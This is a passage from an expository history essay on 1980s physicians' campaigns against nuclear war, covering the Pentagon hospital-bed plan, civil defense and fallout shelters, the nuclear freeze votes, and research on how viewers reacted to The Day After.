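In 1980 the Pentagon announced a plan to reserve beds in civilian hospitals for soldiers wounded abroad. Military hospitals had only 18,000 beds, and the Pentagon wanted another 50,000. *The Hospital Response* (Coleman, 1982) describes the standard agreement, under which a hospital promised at least 50 beds if the president declared a national emergency. The Pentagon would pay the hospital's regular charges.

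PSR urged hospitals not to sign, arguing that the plan was really a preparation for casualties from a limited nuclear war in Europe. The Pentagon said the plan was for conventional war, but its senior health official, John Moxley, conceded that such a war could escalate and that planners had to consider this. Several Catholic hospitals in California refused to take part or withdrew. Mary's Help Hospital in Daly City said it did not want to deceive the public into thinking that medicine could respond effectively to a thermonuclear attack. The University of California's five major hospitals also refused, but cited privacy law and their existing emergency programs.

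The boycott was only partly successful. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) summarizes a March 1982 statement in which the Pentagon said that 433 hospitals had committed nearly 36,000 beds, or 72 percent of its target. The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association supported the plan. GAO's *The Congress Should Mandate Formation of a Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System*, a report by congressional auditors, recommended a mandatory system that also used veterans' hospitals.

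The London calculation can't justify this boycott. It shows that hospitals could not treat 650,000 burn victims from a bombed city. The Pentagon was asking intact American hospitals to treat up to 50,000 soldiers, and those hospitals could have saved many of them, even if some had been hurt by battlefield nuclear weapons. In *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* (1982), the Association of the United States Army accused the physicians of putting politics ahead of the wounded, thousands of whom might die untreated.

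PSR had two better arguments. The first was that the military didn't need the beds, since by PSR's count it could already use or mobilize 112,000. The second was that participating would help make nuclear war seem manageable. But the president of the hospital association said he could not understand how refusing to participate would deter a war. The refusing hospitals had no evidence that it would, and they knew it would leave fewer beds for wounded soldiers in a conventional war.

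### Nuclear winter

The physicians' calculations were about people near the explosions. A family in the countryside, or in a country that took no part in the war, could still hope to escape. *Doctors and the bomb* mentions emigrating to the southern hemisphere as an option for a worried doctor, because little fallout would cross the equator.

In late 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other scientists published calculations that cast doubt on this hope. They estimated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for weeks or months and bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents, even in summer. Crops would fail far from any target. If they were right, evacuees who escaped the blast and fallout could still starve, and so could the people of a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation.

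Sagan, an astronomer famous from television, took the results to the public as an argument for cutting arsenals. This argument was riskier than the one about London's lack of hospital beds because it relied on climate models, which had to estimate how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how long it would stay there. By 1986 other scientists with more detailed models had found much less severe cooling. Their results did not restore confidence in evacuation, since a smaller drop in temperature can still ruin a harvest, but they gave opponents a reason to call the first estimates alarmist.

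### A fear appeal that rejected personal protection

Most health campaigns recommend personal precautions, but the physicians argued against the ones available and asked people to support political efforts to prevent nuclear war instead. Rogers's theory suggests why they may have argued against shelters first. People who believe that a refuge under the stairs will protect them feel less need to press their government to prevent a war.

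The approach could also take away the one precaution people trusted without giving them another. Someone who accepts that shelters are useless, but doubts that citizens can influence governments, is as frightened as before, and Witte would expect them to turn to fear control. *Doctors and the bomb* predicted that some doctors would respond in this way, saying they were too busy to bother with the subject and going on with their daily work, while others would emigrate or campaign.

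This danger was probably smaller in the United States than it appears, because most adults already doubted that they would survive a nuclear war. Survivalists, who trusted their preparations, had more hope to lose. To move other people to act, the physicians had to make prevention seem possible.

The physicians could show by counting hospital beds that treatment would fail, but they had much less evidence that letters to Congress would have any effect or that a freeze would reduce the risk of war. Doctors who recommend preventing polio can offer a vaccine, whereas people disagreed about how to prevent nuclear war. FEMA claimed that its program would help, and supporters of the new missiles in Europe believed that the missiles would too.

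Doctors' expertise in burns gave them no special knowledge of Soviet intentions. American and Soviet doctors in the international physicians' group had agreed on what a war would do, which was some evidence that cooperation was possible. But Soviet doctors could not freely campaign against their government's weapons, so their agreement was weak evidence that Moscow would accept a treaty.

### The strongest case for civil defense

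Even if medicine could do little after a nuclear attack, shelters might still save lives, because people who avoid a heavy dose of radiation don't need hospital care for radiation sickness. Fallout also weakens quickly. Abrams gives the standard rule that its intensity drops to a tenth of the initial level after 7 hours and to a hundredth after 49.

Suppose that fallout arrives an hour after an explosion and gives people outdoors 300 rads an hour, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation. Under that rule, the total dose outdoors over the next two days is about 2.7 times the initial hourly rate:

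*in the open: 2.7 × 300 = 810 rads*

*in a basement that blocks nine tenths: 810 ÷ 10 = 81 rads*

According to Abrams, hospital care often determines whether a person survives a dose between 300 and 1,000 rads. A dose of 81 rads would rarely kill an otherwise healthy person. Shelter would also help the injured by reducing their exposure to radiation. In an experiment Abrams cites, a dose of 100 rads killed none of the unburned dogs, but it raised the death rate among dogs with burns over a fifth of the body from 12 percent to 75 percent.

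After a limited attack, people could then leave the area, and hospitals elsewhere could take the injured. A nationwide attack would be much harder to survive. In the FEMA estimates that Abrams used, a third of the population would face initial levels of 3,000 to 10,000 rads an hour. At 3,000 rads an hour, people in the same basement would receive 810 rads. They would need to stay for weeks in a shelter that had far more earth over it and blocked 99 percent of the radiation. People can build such shelters, but not in the few minutes before a missile arrives.

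Defenders of civil defense could make their case without promising that everyone would survive. In 1982 Michael Prophet, a doctor at Britain's health department, told a meeting of physicians that the government could not base its plans on the very worst case. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* argued that civil defense would save tens of millions of Americans in a war. It added that a large Soviet advantage in civil defense was dangerous, because Soviet leaders might believe they could strike first and survive the response.

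If FEMA's estimates were right, civil defense could even have protected people better than a freeze. Take the one-in-three lifetime chance of war from the Pittsburgh survey and suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a freeze would cut it to one in four. FEMA expected 60 percent of Americans to die in a large attack under existing arrangements and hoped to reduce this to 20 percent. For an average American, the risks would be:

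| Policy | Chance of war | Chance of dying if war comes | Overall risk of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 in 3 | 60% | 20% |
| Freeze | 1 in 4 | 60% | 15% |
| Civil defense, if FEMA was right | 1 in 3 | 20% | 7% |
| Civil defense, if half still died | 1 in 3 | 50% | 17% |

The comparison leaves out a war's effects on survivors, but it shows how much depended on FEMA's estimate. If civil defense cut the death toll to a half or a third, opposing it as a distraction from politics would have been hard to defend. If half the population still died, the freeze in this example would be the better policy, though a country could adopt both in either case.

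The physicians had good reasons to doubt FEMA's figure. It assumed several days of warning and an orderly evacuation of 145 million people. The BMA's experts believed that any use of nuclear weapons in Europe would quickly lead to a massive exchange, so they gave little weight to plans for a limited attack. FEMA's survival rate also left out deaths after the attack. The experts pointed out that people who came out of a shelter alive would still face infection, contaminated water, and shortages of food and fuel, and they could die in the following winter.

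The critics also objected that civil defense would make war more likely, either by alarming the Soviet Union or by persuading American leaders that they could win. In the last row of the table, the chance of war would only have to rise from 33 to 40 percent to cancel the benefit. But if FEMA was right about survival, war would have to become certain to cancel it. Nobody could measure such an effect, and FEMA had no better evidence for its claim that civil defense would deter an attack. The program cost about a dollar per person, so it probably did little to change either government's willingness to fight.

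The physicians had good grounds for saying that hospitals could not cope with a nuclear attack on cities, and for arguing against relying on mass evacuation. They did not show that staying in a basement was pointless, and people who drew that conclusion from them could have died because they did not take shelter.

### What became of the programs

The American program never grew to the size Reagan had proposed. His plan would have cost an average of $600 million a year, but by early 1985 FEMA was receiving $181 million for civil defense. The White House budget office then proposed cutting this to $119 million. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* (1985), the cut apparently meant the end of crisis relocation. By then Reagan had promised a different kind of protection, a defense against missiles.

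The physicians did not turn the public against civil defense. The Heritage Foundation cited polls that consistently showed strong support for it, and in May 1984 the House voted 301 to 87 against abolishing spending on protection from nuclear attack. Civil defense had many mild supporters, but no powerful group made it a top priority. The evacuation plan also had practical problems that were obvious to voters without the physicians' warnings.

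After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried more about terrorists with a single, relatively small bomb. In *Preparing Hospitals, Doctors, and Nurses for a Terrorist Attack*, Dworkin (2002) writes that high-ranking officials had privately admitted during the Cold War that the health care system could do little. He argues that it could save many lives after a terrorist attack if hospitals prepared for one. American official advice in the 2020s is to get inside the nearest solid building, go to the basement or the middle, and stay there for at least 24 hours unless the authorities say otherwise. This advice relies on the rapid decay of fallout and does not involve building shelters from logs or evacuating cities.

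The best-known official studies of the health effects of nuclear war date from the 1980s. In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly voted to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's member states asked it to update its own studies.

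## How the freeze campaign gave frightened people something to do

The physicians told audiences that only prevention could protect them from nuclear war, but their listeners could not prevent one on their own. In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, which gave people something specific to ask for. Over the next two years millions of Americans signed petitions for it, marched for it or voted for it. Most of this took little time or knowledge, and it let people see how many others agreed with them. It was weaker evidence that governments would listen, and specialists disagreed about whether a freeze would make war less likely.

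### What the freeze would stop

Forsberg had been an editor at a peace research institute in Stockholm and was studying military policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* traces the proposal to a speech she gave to peace activists in December 1979. Several of their groups were already calling for the United States alone to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that the great majority of Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. She then wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which her institute and three peace groups published in April 1980. The goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she says in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

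According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter in a study of arms control, Forsberg wanted both countries to stop:

- producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons
- testing nuclear weapons and assembling new warheads
- testing, producing and deploying missiles designed to carry nuclear warheads
- adding aircraft designed mainly to carry nuclear weapons

Each side could keep the weapons it had and replace worn-out parts, or even whole missiles with others of the same type, until the two governments agreed on reductions.

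Forsberg also argued that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a mutual halt would leave neither country behind. The Soviet Union had more and larger land-based missiles, while the United States had more long-range warheads, many of them on submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union had rejected an American offer of a partial freeze in 1964 because it was well behind at the time.

The weapons that most worried Forsberg were new missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them at the first warning, which may be false. The freeze would keep out new missiles of this kind, and its ban on missile tests would gradually make both sides less sure that a surprise attack would work. Take an invented case in which one country aims two warheads at each of the other's 1,000 silos.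 If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, the attacker can expect 40 missiles to survive:

*1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40*

If the attacker can count on only a 60 percent chance of success against each target, it has to expect 160 targets to survive. A freeze could therefore make war less likely even though each side kept more than 20,000 warheads.

Earlier treaties had set ceilings on weapons, and negotiators had to define what counted toward them. During the SALT II talks they struggled to define a heavy bomber, because the Soviet Union used some of the same aircraft for reconnaissance, and they argued at length over whether the Soviet Backfire counted as one. Citizens had to follow such arguments to judge the ceilings, but to judge the freeze they only had to decide whether both sides should stop the arms race. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) credits much of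 the campaign's success to this simplicity, which made it easier for people to believe they could act.

Critics thought the proposal was too simple. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it "a false answer" to real problems. Even some supporters of arms control expected a freeze to take years to negotiate and to draw attention away from SALT II, which was ready to ratify. One difficulty was that many fighter planes could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs. Forsberg's side suggested allowing new planes only if they had no nuclear equipment, allowing them only as replacements for old ones, or leaving them out of the freeze and controlling their warheads instead. Freeze supporters also argued that a complete ban needs fewer definitions than a set of quotas, and that diplomats had already worked out many of its elements in earlier talks.

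The critics were probably right about the negotiations. Diplomats would have had plenty to argue about with three possible rules for one type of aircraft. But voters can reasonably choose a goal and leave such details to specialists, as they do when they vote on taxes or schools.

### Detecting a violation

Each side would check on the other mainly with satellites and other intelligence, and with some inspections on the ground. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspected civilian nuclear plants in many countries to make sure nobody diverted material to weapons. Soviet plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium were large, hard to hide and well known to American intelligence.

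In a 1982 article in *Scientific American*, Forsberg, in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, argued that a freeze had to be complete to make verification easier. If a treaty allows a country 100 new missiles a year, an inspector who sees a busy missile factory has to find out how many it is making. If the treaty allows none, the activity itself is evidence of cheating. A complete freeze also gives the other side several chances to catch a cheater. Suppose a secret weapons program has to go through five stages, from making plutonium to training crews, and American intelligence has a 30 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance that it notices at least one is

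*1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent*

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that hiding one stage does not help hide the next. It also assumes the cheater needs all five stages. A country with spare plutonium and spare missiles might only need to assemble warheads, and the chance of catching it would then be 30 percent.

The Reagan administration said a freeze could not be verified. It had little confidence that even very intrusive inspections would detect warhead assembly. Some analysts who had considered SALT II verifiable shared part of this concern and doubted that either government would accept inspections intrusive enough to resolve it.

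Freeze supporters replied that a few secret warheads would make little difference. If a country with 25,000 warheads secretly built 500 more, it would increase its arsenal by 2 percent. It could not rely on a new type of missile without testing it, and tests are much easier to detect. The Federation of American Scientists (1982) added that Soviet planners did not know everything American intelligence could see, so they could not be certain of getting away with even a small violation.

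The administration was right that parts of the freeze would be hard to verify, but that alone did not make a freeze dangerous. Undetected cheating would matter if it could threaten a country's ability to retaliate, and a few hundred extra warheads of old types would not do that to the United States. The political problem was harder, because supporters could not answer the short question "What if they cheat?" without making this whole argument.

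### The first votes

Forsberg and another activist, George Sommaripa, planned a campaign that would run in stages from 1980 to 1984. They wanted to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and other large organizations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. But supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the campaign's leaders.

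The question asked voters in three state senate districts whether to instruct their senator to support a resolution asking the president to propose a mutual moratorium to the Soviet Union, and Congress to spend the money saved on civilian needs. The official town results in Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980* (1980) show 95,079 votes in favor and 65,643 against across the three districts, or 59 percent in favor. The proposal carried 57 of the 62 cities and towns, two fewer than Wittner reports.

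In the university town of Amherst, 76 percent voted yes. The proposal lost by 178 votes in Springfield, the largest city in the three districts, where 28 percent of voters left the question blank, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics. Across the three districts, 34,167 people left it blank, so yes voters were slightly less than half of everyone who cast a ballot. Some yes voters may also have cared more about the civilian spending than about the moratorium.

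Reagan won the presidency on the same day as the local freeze vote. Randy Kehler, a former schoolteacher who had helped run the local campaign, concluded that people could vote for Reagan without supporting the arms race. The freeze proposal had attracted little notice before the vote but began to draw wide support afterward. Voting on it took very little effort for people who were already at the polls, and within hours supporters had a number they could show to people in other towns.

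But the number showed only that neighbors agreed. A state senator had no say over missiles and could only help pass the request on to Washington.

In March 1981 peace groups held a national conference in Washington and agreed to promote the freeze. They chose Kehler as coordinator, turned down offers of office space from East Coast groups, and set up headquarters in St. Louis to appeal to the political mainstream. Hundreds of national organizations eventually endorsed the freeze, including the American Nurses Association, the U.S. Conference of Mayors and most large churches. Many had never taken a position on defense before. Their members could now hear about the freeze from people they knew at meetings they already attended.

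### One resident of Conway, New Hampshire

Many small New England towns govern themselves partly through an annual town meeting, where voters debate and decide a list of questions called the warrant. Most Vermont towns held theirs on March 2, 1982. The next morning, Tedford (1982), in *129 Towns Back Freeze Of Weapons*, reported that 129 towns had voted for a freeze, 18 had voted against it and six had put off the question. Pittsfield supported it by 43 to 2, and Danville opposed it by 152 to 73. Wittner gives a later count of 159 towns in favor out of 180, while The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power* says the question was on the warrant in 192 towns and failed in 32. In all three counts, more than 80 percent of the towns that decided the question supported the freeze.

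Sally McAlpine of Conway, New Hampshire, helped put the freeze on the town's warrant that March as Article 37. Mt. Ear Chronicles' *Conway Town Meeting* (1982) describes the debate. The warrant also covered garbage, zoning and a ban on new water slides, and some residents objected that nuclear weapons didn't belong on it. McAlpine told the meeting that her article concerned life on the planet, the most important issue of all. "It isn't an issue of how much we may hate the Russians," she said. She thought both countries were on the wrong track.

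Her opponents doubted the other two links. Several said the Soviet Union's conduct in Poland and Afghanistan showed that nobody could trust it, and that it would gain from a freeze because it was ahead in nuclear missiles in Europe. Joe Sullivan drew applause when he asked how many Russian towns would consider the question at their town meetings. Bill Marvel also drew applause when he answered that Americans had all the more reason to speak up if Russians could not. He added that Reagan had said the week before that he wanted to know how Americans felt.

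After 20 minutes the article lost by 131 votes to 112. If ten people had changed sides, it would have passed, as it did in 27 other New Hampshire communities. Taking part had been easy enough for McAlpine, and she now knew that 112 people in the room agreed with her, which she could not have learned by writing a private letter to Congress. She also learned that a slight majority did not. Public votes can therefore discourage supporters in some towns while encouraging them in others.

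Sullivan's question was serious because Brezhnev did not need the approval of voters at town meetings. Still, Soviet leaders endorsed versions of a freeze in 1982 and formally proposed a comprehensive one at the United Nations in October 1983, which was some evidence that they would negotiate. But the administration called the 1983 proposal propaganda, and a Soviet endorsement was unlikely to reassure people who thought a freeze would favor Moscow.

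### The argument about Soviet advantages

Reagan said he rejected the freeze mainly because of the objection raised in Conway. On March 31, 1982, he said that the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority" and that an immediate freeze would preserve it. His administration pointed out that the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of long-range land-based missile in ten years, while the United States had deployed none. In Europe, the Soviet Union had about 600 intermediate-range missiles that could hit American allies, and the United States had no comparable missiles there. A freeze would cancel the missiles NATO planned to deploy.

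The campaign answered that Europe's security depended on the overall balance, since each superpower had many times the weapons it needed to destroy the other's cities. Some critics accepted that the overall balance was equal but worried that a freeze would leave American land-based missiles vulnerable and prevent the United States from replacing them with safer ones. Soviet engineers could keep improving their air defenses and their methods of finding submarines, which Forsberg's freeze did not cover. Adding these defenses to the freeze would have met the objection but made the agreement harder to verify.

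The facts supported the critics on missiles in Europe, but their case that a freeze would soon endanger the United States was weaker. Even those who worried about American submarines conceded that the threat to them might not be great yet, and a Soviet leader who destroyed every American land-based missile would still face the warheads at sea. Soviet defenses might have improved enough over 20 or 30 years to change that, so the freeze looked safer as a first step toward reductions than as a permanent arrangement. Its supporters intended reductions to follow, but the freeze itself did not guarantee them.

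Reagan also attacked the people behind the campaign, telling reporters in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped start it. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that, according to FBI and CIA officials, there was no evidence that the Soviet Union directed or manipulated the movement. A declassified FBI report supported the chairman in March 1983.

### A march, a petition and the November ballots

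People whose town had no vote on the freeze could sign the campaign's petition. More than 2.3 million people signed, and organizers delivered the signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations. Signing took a minute, and signers could see from the total that others had done the same.

On June 12, 1982, nearly a million people demonstrated in New York under the slogan "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs." Wittner calls it the largest political rally in the country up to that time. Traveling to New York took most people far more effort than signing a petition, so the march better showed how much its participants cared. But it was a poor measure of national opinion, because people who opposed the freeze or had no opinion could stay home.

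The ballots that autumn did count opponents. Austin Ranney, a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, compiled the statewide results in an article preserved in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze (5 of 16)*, a White House file:

| Place | Voted yes | Turnout on the question, as a share of voting-age population |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 76% | 24.4% |
| Massachusetts | 74% | 40.8% |
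| District of Columbia | 70% | 23.3% |
| New Jersey | 66% | 34.3% |
| Oregon | 62% | 50.4% |
| Rhode Island | 59% | 37.7% |
| North Dakota | 58% | 50.3% |
| Michigan | 57% | 42.7% |
| California | 52% | 39.6% |
| Arizona | 41% | 32.5% |

Together, about 9.9 million people voted for the freeze and 7.0 million voted against it, giving it 58 percent of the vote. Wittner counts ten states, probably because he includes Montana, where voters opposed basing a new missile in the state. He adds that the freeze passed in all but three of the 37 cities and counties that voted on it. About a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which he says made it the largest single-issue referendum in the country's history.

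Ranney noted that the freeze had not drawn the unusually large turnout that some observers predicted. Turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for the year's 64 most prominent ballot measures. The freeze average rises to 41 percent without two low figures, from Wisconsin's September vote and the District of Columbia. But slightly more Californians voted on handgun control and on bottle deposits than on the freeze. Most people who voted on nuclear weapons in November 1982 would probably have gone to the polls anyway.

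The freeze did better in opinion polls than in the state votes. In April 1982 an AP/NBC poll found 74 percent in favor and 18 percent against. Wittner reports that five polls from 1983 averaged 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against, almost the same as six polls from 1982. The states that voted were not a representative sample of the country, and voters differ from the adults whom pollsters call. Voters had also heard from opponents, including Reagan, who warned in July 1982 in California, where the result was closest, that a freeze would expose the country to nuclear blackmail.

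The AP/NBC question was about a freeze that was both mutual and verifiable. People who said yes were supporting a policy under which the United States could detect Soviet cheating, and their answers don't show how many would still have said yes if they had thought it could not. Joe Sullivan could have told a pollster that he supported a verifiable freeze and then voted against Article 37 because he did not believe one was possible. The polls therefore show wide agreement with the goal but don't measure how many people were confident that a freeze would work.

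The campaign also changed its wording. The 1980 question in western Massachusetts did not mention verification. A 1982 question in Andover and part of Lawrence, in the northeast of the state, asked for "verification safeguards satisfactory to both countries" and had no clause about civilian spending. It won 74 percent, according to Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1982* (1982). That was 15 points more than the 1980 question won. The new wording may have helped, but the gap does not measure the effect of mentioning verification, because the towns were different and the freeze had become much better known.

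### What a symbolic vote could do

A vote on a resolution can give people more confidence than its effects justify. If each of the other 242 voters in Conway had tossed a coin, McAlpine would have had about a 1 in 20 chance of casting the deciding vote. In the earlier example, the Ohio woman's letter had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding whether there was a freeze, but McAlpine's vote could decide only what Conway asked its members of Congress to do. To compare the two, one would have to multiply the 1 in 20 by the chance that Conway's request decided whether there was a freeze, which may have been extremely small.

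The campaign's best reply was that officials would find it hard to ignore hundreds of such requests. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one house in 23 state legislatures had endorsed the freeze. Ohio's Senate passed its resolution in May 1983 by 19 votes to 14, after a Republican opponent's amendment had failed 17 to 16. A letter from the woman in Ohio to an undecided state senator could therefore have mattered a good deal to the resolution, whatever its effect on the arms race. The Senate's judiciary committee also used public fear as an argument in the text it sent to senators. It claimed that the threat of nuclear war was harming citizens psychologically and "especially crippling our children," which went well beyond what researchers had shown.

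Some specialists endorsed the freeze without expecting either government to adopt it. They doubted that it was the best policy but thought public pressure would push Reagan back into negotiations. For them, the idea that public action could influence governments mattered more than the details of the proposal, and a symbolic vote could succeed even if nobody ever signed a freeze treaty. An ordinary voter who expected a yes vote to stop warhead production soon was much less realistic, and Congress never enacted a binding freeze.

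Winning also left local groups without an obvious next step. A year after the Vermont votes, The Burlington Free Press reported that only a small number of towns had taken up freeze questions again, some in a different form. Nine voted yes, six voted no, two reaffirmed their earlier votes and one put off the question.

### How organizers talked about danger and duty

The sociologist Robert Benford studied how people in the movement persuaded one another to act. Benford (1993), in *You Could Be the 100th Monkey*, used four years of fieldwork in the nuclear disarmament movement. The title alludes to a fable popular among activists, in which all the monkeys on a group of islands suddenly take up a new habit once the hundredth monkey has learned it. The moral was that one more person might be enough to tip the balance. Benford identified four kinds of reasons that activists gave for taking part:

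- severity: a nuclear war would be catastrophic
- urgency: it could happen soon
- efficacy: people acting together could prevent it
- propriety: people had a duty to try

Benford and Snow (2000) report in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* that these reasons for acting sometimes worked against each other. When activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they became less confident that they could do anything about it, and they compensated by talking more about duty.

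Experimenters can vary threat and efficacy separately, but Benford's activists found this harder. The more urgent a danger is, the less time a slow remedy has to work. Forsberg's plan took four years to reach national politics, and a treaty would have taken longer. If the whole process took five years and the risk of war were 2 percent a year, the chance of getting a freeze before a war would be 90 percent. At a risk of 30 percent a year, the chance would be only 17 percent. A speaker who convinces an audience of the higher figure therefore strengthens the case for a freeze while giving them less reason to expect one in time.

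An appeal to duty avoids this problem because it does not depend on the chance of success. It can keep a discouraged group going, but it also makes it easier to continue with tactics that don't work. Benford observed how activists talked rather than running an experiment, so his study can't show how much their confidence fell or whether duty kept many of them from quitting. The activists he studied had also already joined, and someone hearing about the freeze for the first time may not feel any duty to work for it.

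In a companion study, which Benford and Snow also summarize, Benford examined disputes inside the movement. Peace groups agreed that the danger was grave but fought bitterly over its cause. Some blamed the United States, the Soviet Union or both, while others blamed the arms industry, capitalism, runaway technology or a general moral decline. The freeze let them work together without agreeing on the cause. McAlpine could ask people who hated the Russians to vote with her because Article 37 did not require them to say who had started the arms race.

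Agreement became harder when organizers attached other causes to the freeze. Benford found that attempts to broaden the movement's message led to more quarrels over principles, efficiency and which group controlled what. The New York marchers' slogan, like the 1980 ballot question, linked the freeze to social spending. This gave unions and antipoverty groups a reason to join, but it could put off a conservative who feared nuclear war and wanted lower taxes. Opponents could use the spending issue too. The amendment that failed by one vote in Ohio would have asked for negotiated reductions instead of a freeze and returned the money saved to taxpayers.

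Peace groups also invited people who had worked in defense or intelligence to speak at rallies, including Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg. Few people in an audience could judge whether the American and Soviet arsenals were equal or whether satellites could detect cheating, so they had to decide whom to trust. A retired admiral was harder to dismiss as naive about the Soviet Union than a lifelong peace activist.

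## What watching The Day After did to viewers

Freeze organizers mostly reached people who came to a meeting, signed a petition or saw the question on a ballot. On November 20, 1983, ABC reached about 100 million people with *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Social scientists ran dozens of studies and found that viewers imagined nuclear war as worse than they had before and thought about it more for a few weeks, but their opinions about nuclear policy did not measurably change. The film neither won viewers over to the freeze, as activists had hoped, nor caused the panic or despair that conservatives and many health professionals had expected.

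### The film

Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, had the idea for *The Day After* after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. Overpeck recounts in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (2012) that Stoddard wanted to show what a nuclear war would do to ordinary Americans rather than to people in the president's bunker. The filmmakers turned down government help because the Defense Department insisted that the script blame the Soviet Union for the war. They also cut a reference to the new American missiles going to Western Europe.

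The film is set in Kansas City and around Lawrence, Kansas, a university town in a region with many missile silos. As a crisis in Germany worsens, a farmer, Jim Dahlberg, prepares a shelter while his family plans his daughter's wedding. After the missiles fall, Dr. Russell Oakes treats the injured in Lawrence, at the area's only working hospital. Farmers scoff when the government asks them to scrape off several inches of contaminated soil before planting again. Squatters kill Dahlberg, and his daughter falls ill from radiation. In the last scene Oakes, who is dying, weeps in the ruins of his home while a stranger comforts him.

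Nobody in the film expresses a political opinion about nuclear weapons, and ABC called the film apolitical. But the writer, Edward Hume, relied on antinuclear books, material from Physicians for Social Responsibility, and two government publications that described the destruction in detail. The director, Nicholas Meyer, told journalists that ABC was spending millions "to go on the air and call Ronald Reagan a liar." He meant that the film contradicted officials who said a nuclear war would be survivable.

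Advance estimates of the audience for *The Day After* ranged from 30 to 80 million. The film drew more viewers than any previous television film. Forty-six percent of homes with a television tuned in, and the film had 62 percent of the audience at that hour.

### Two recommended actions for one threat

In fear-appeal terms, *The Day After* depicted a severe threat but recommended no action. Both the freeze movement and the Reagan administration tried to supply the missing recommendation.

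Freeze groups obtained copies of the film in advance and sent local activists kits for holding viewing parties, including discussion questions. They wanted local advertisements to carry local organizers' telephone numbers as well as a national hotline. One organizer suggested using the American flag so that peace work would not look unpatriotic. Members of PSR appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programs around the time of the broadcast. In Lawrence, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil, and the mayor offered the town as a site for disarmament talks between Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

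A group called the Day Before planned a hundred community forums much like Joanna Macy's despair workshops. Another group wanted to advertise its toll-free number, 800-NUCLEAR, during the film, but ABC refused to run the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. So viewers who weren't watching at a party had to get the movement's advice from other programs or find it themselves.

Conservatives objected that the film aroused fear without explaining how to prevent a war. William Rusher, the publisher of *National Review*, predicted "ignorant public hysteria." David Gergen, the White House communications director, said that the film would leave many people feeling hopeless and that it did not address the more important question of prevention.

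Immediately after the film, ABC aired a live discussion program, *Viewpoint*, which opened with the administration's response in an interview with Secretary of State George Shultz. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said American policy had been based on that for decades. He said the United States kept nuclear weapons only to make sure that nobody used them. A panel followed with Henry Kissinger, Robert McNamara, Brent Scowcroft, William F. Buckley, Carl Sagan and the writer Elie Wiesel. Kissinger called the film simple-minded and warned against making policy by "scaring ourselves to death." Two days later, Reagan called the film well handled and said his policies were meant to prevent the war it depicted.

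Shultz's response was effective because he did not dispute anything the film showed. A viewer could accept every scene and conclude either that both superpowers should stop building missiles or that the United States needed enough missiles to deter an attack.

### Why there was no panic

The American Psychiatric Association, the American Academy of Pediatrics and ABC itself all warned about the film's possible psychological effects. Some psychiatrists said nobody should watch it alone. According to Mental Floss, John Cullum, who played Dahlberg, came on screen before the broadcast to warn parents that the film was "unusually disturbing" and that they should keep young children away. Education Week (1983) reported that an educators' group gave teachers questions for the next day's classes, such as how the film had made students feel, and that ABC distributed an eight-page guide for viewers.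 PSR members cleared their schedules for the following day to help distressed viewers.

The hotlines were mostly quiet. An operator in the Washington area said people seemed to have reacted thoughtfully rather than in panic. Some viewers found the film hard to bear. One in Houston reported having been about to pass out, and a ten-year-old who seemed to be watching alone called a Washington station. Researchers who telephoned parents the next night found that the film had not upset children very much overall, though it had upset older children more than younger ones. Warnings that concentrated on the youngest viewers may therefore have focused on the wrong age group, perhaps because small children see only a flash and some rubble and don't understand, as teenagers do, that it could happen.

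The best measurements of immediate distress come from a very small study. In *War of the Worlds Revisited*, Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987) gave mood questionnaires to 37 people just before and just after they watched the film at a church, at a medical school or at home. They asked participants to repeat the questionnaires 72 hours later, and 19 did. On a standard 20-item anxiety scale, the average score rose from 40.9 before the film to 54.7 after it. Of the 32 people with usable answers, 28 became more anxious and four less anxious. Depression and hostility also rose.

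Men's anxiety scores rose by about 11 points during *The Day After*, compared with 14 points in an earlier study of men watching a film of woodworking shop accidents. Their depression scores rose by 7 points, compared with 4.5 for men who watched a documentary about a slaughterhouse. If the men in these studies were comparable, *The Day After* was more depressing than the slaughterhouse film but no more frightening than the accidents. The researchers suggested that viewers either defended themselves against the thought of nuclear war or found a workshop accident more relevant to their lives.

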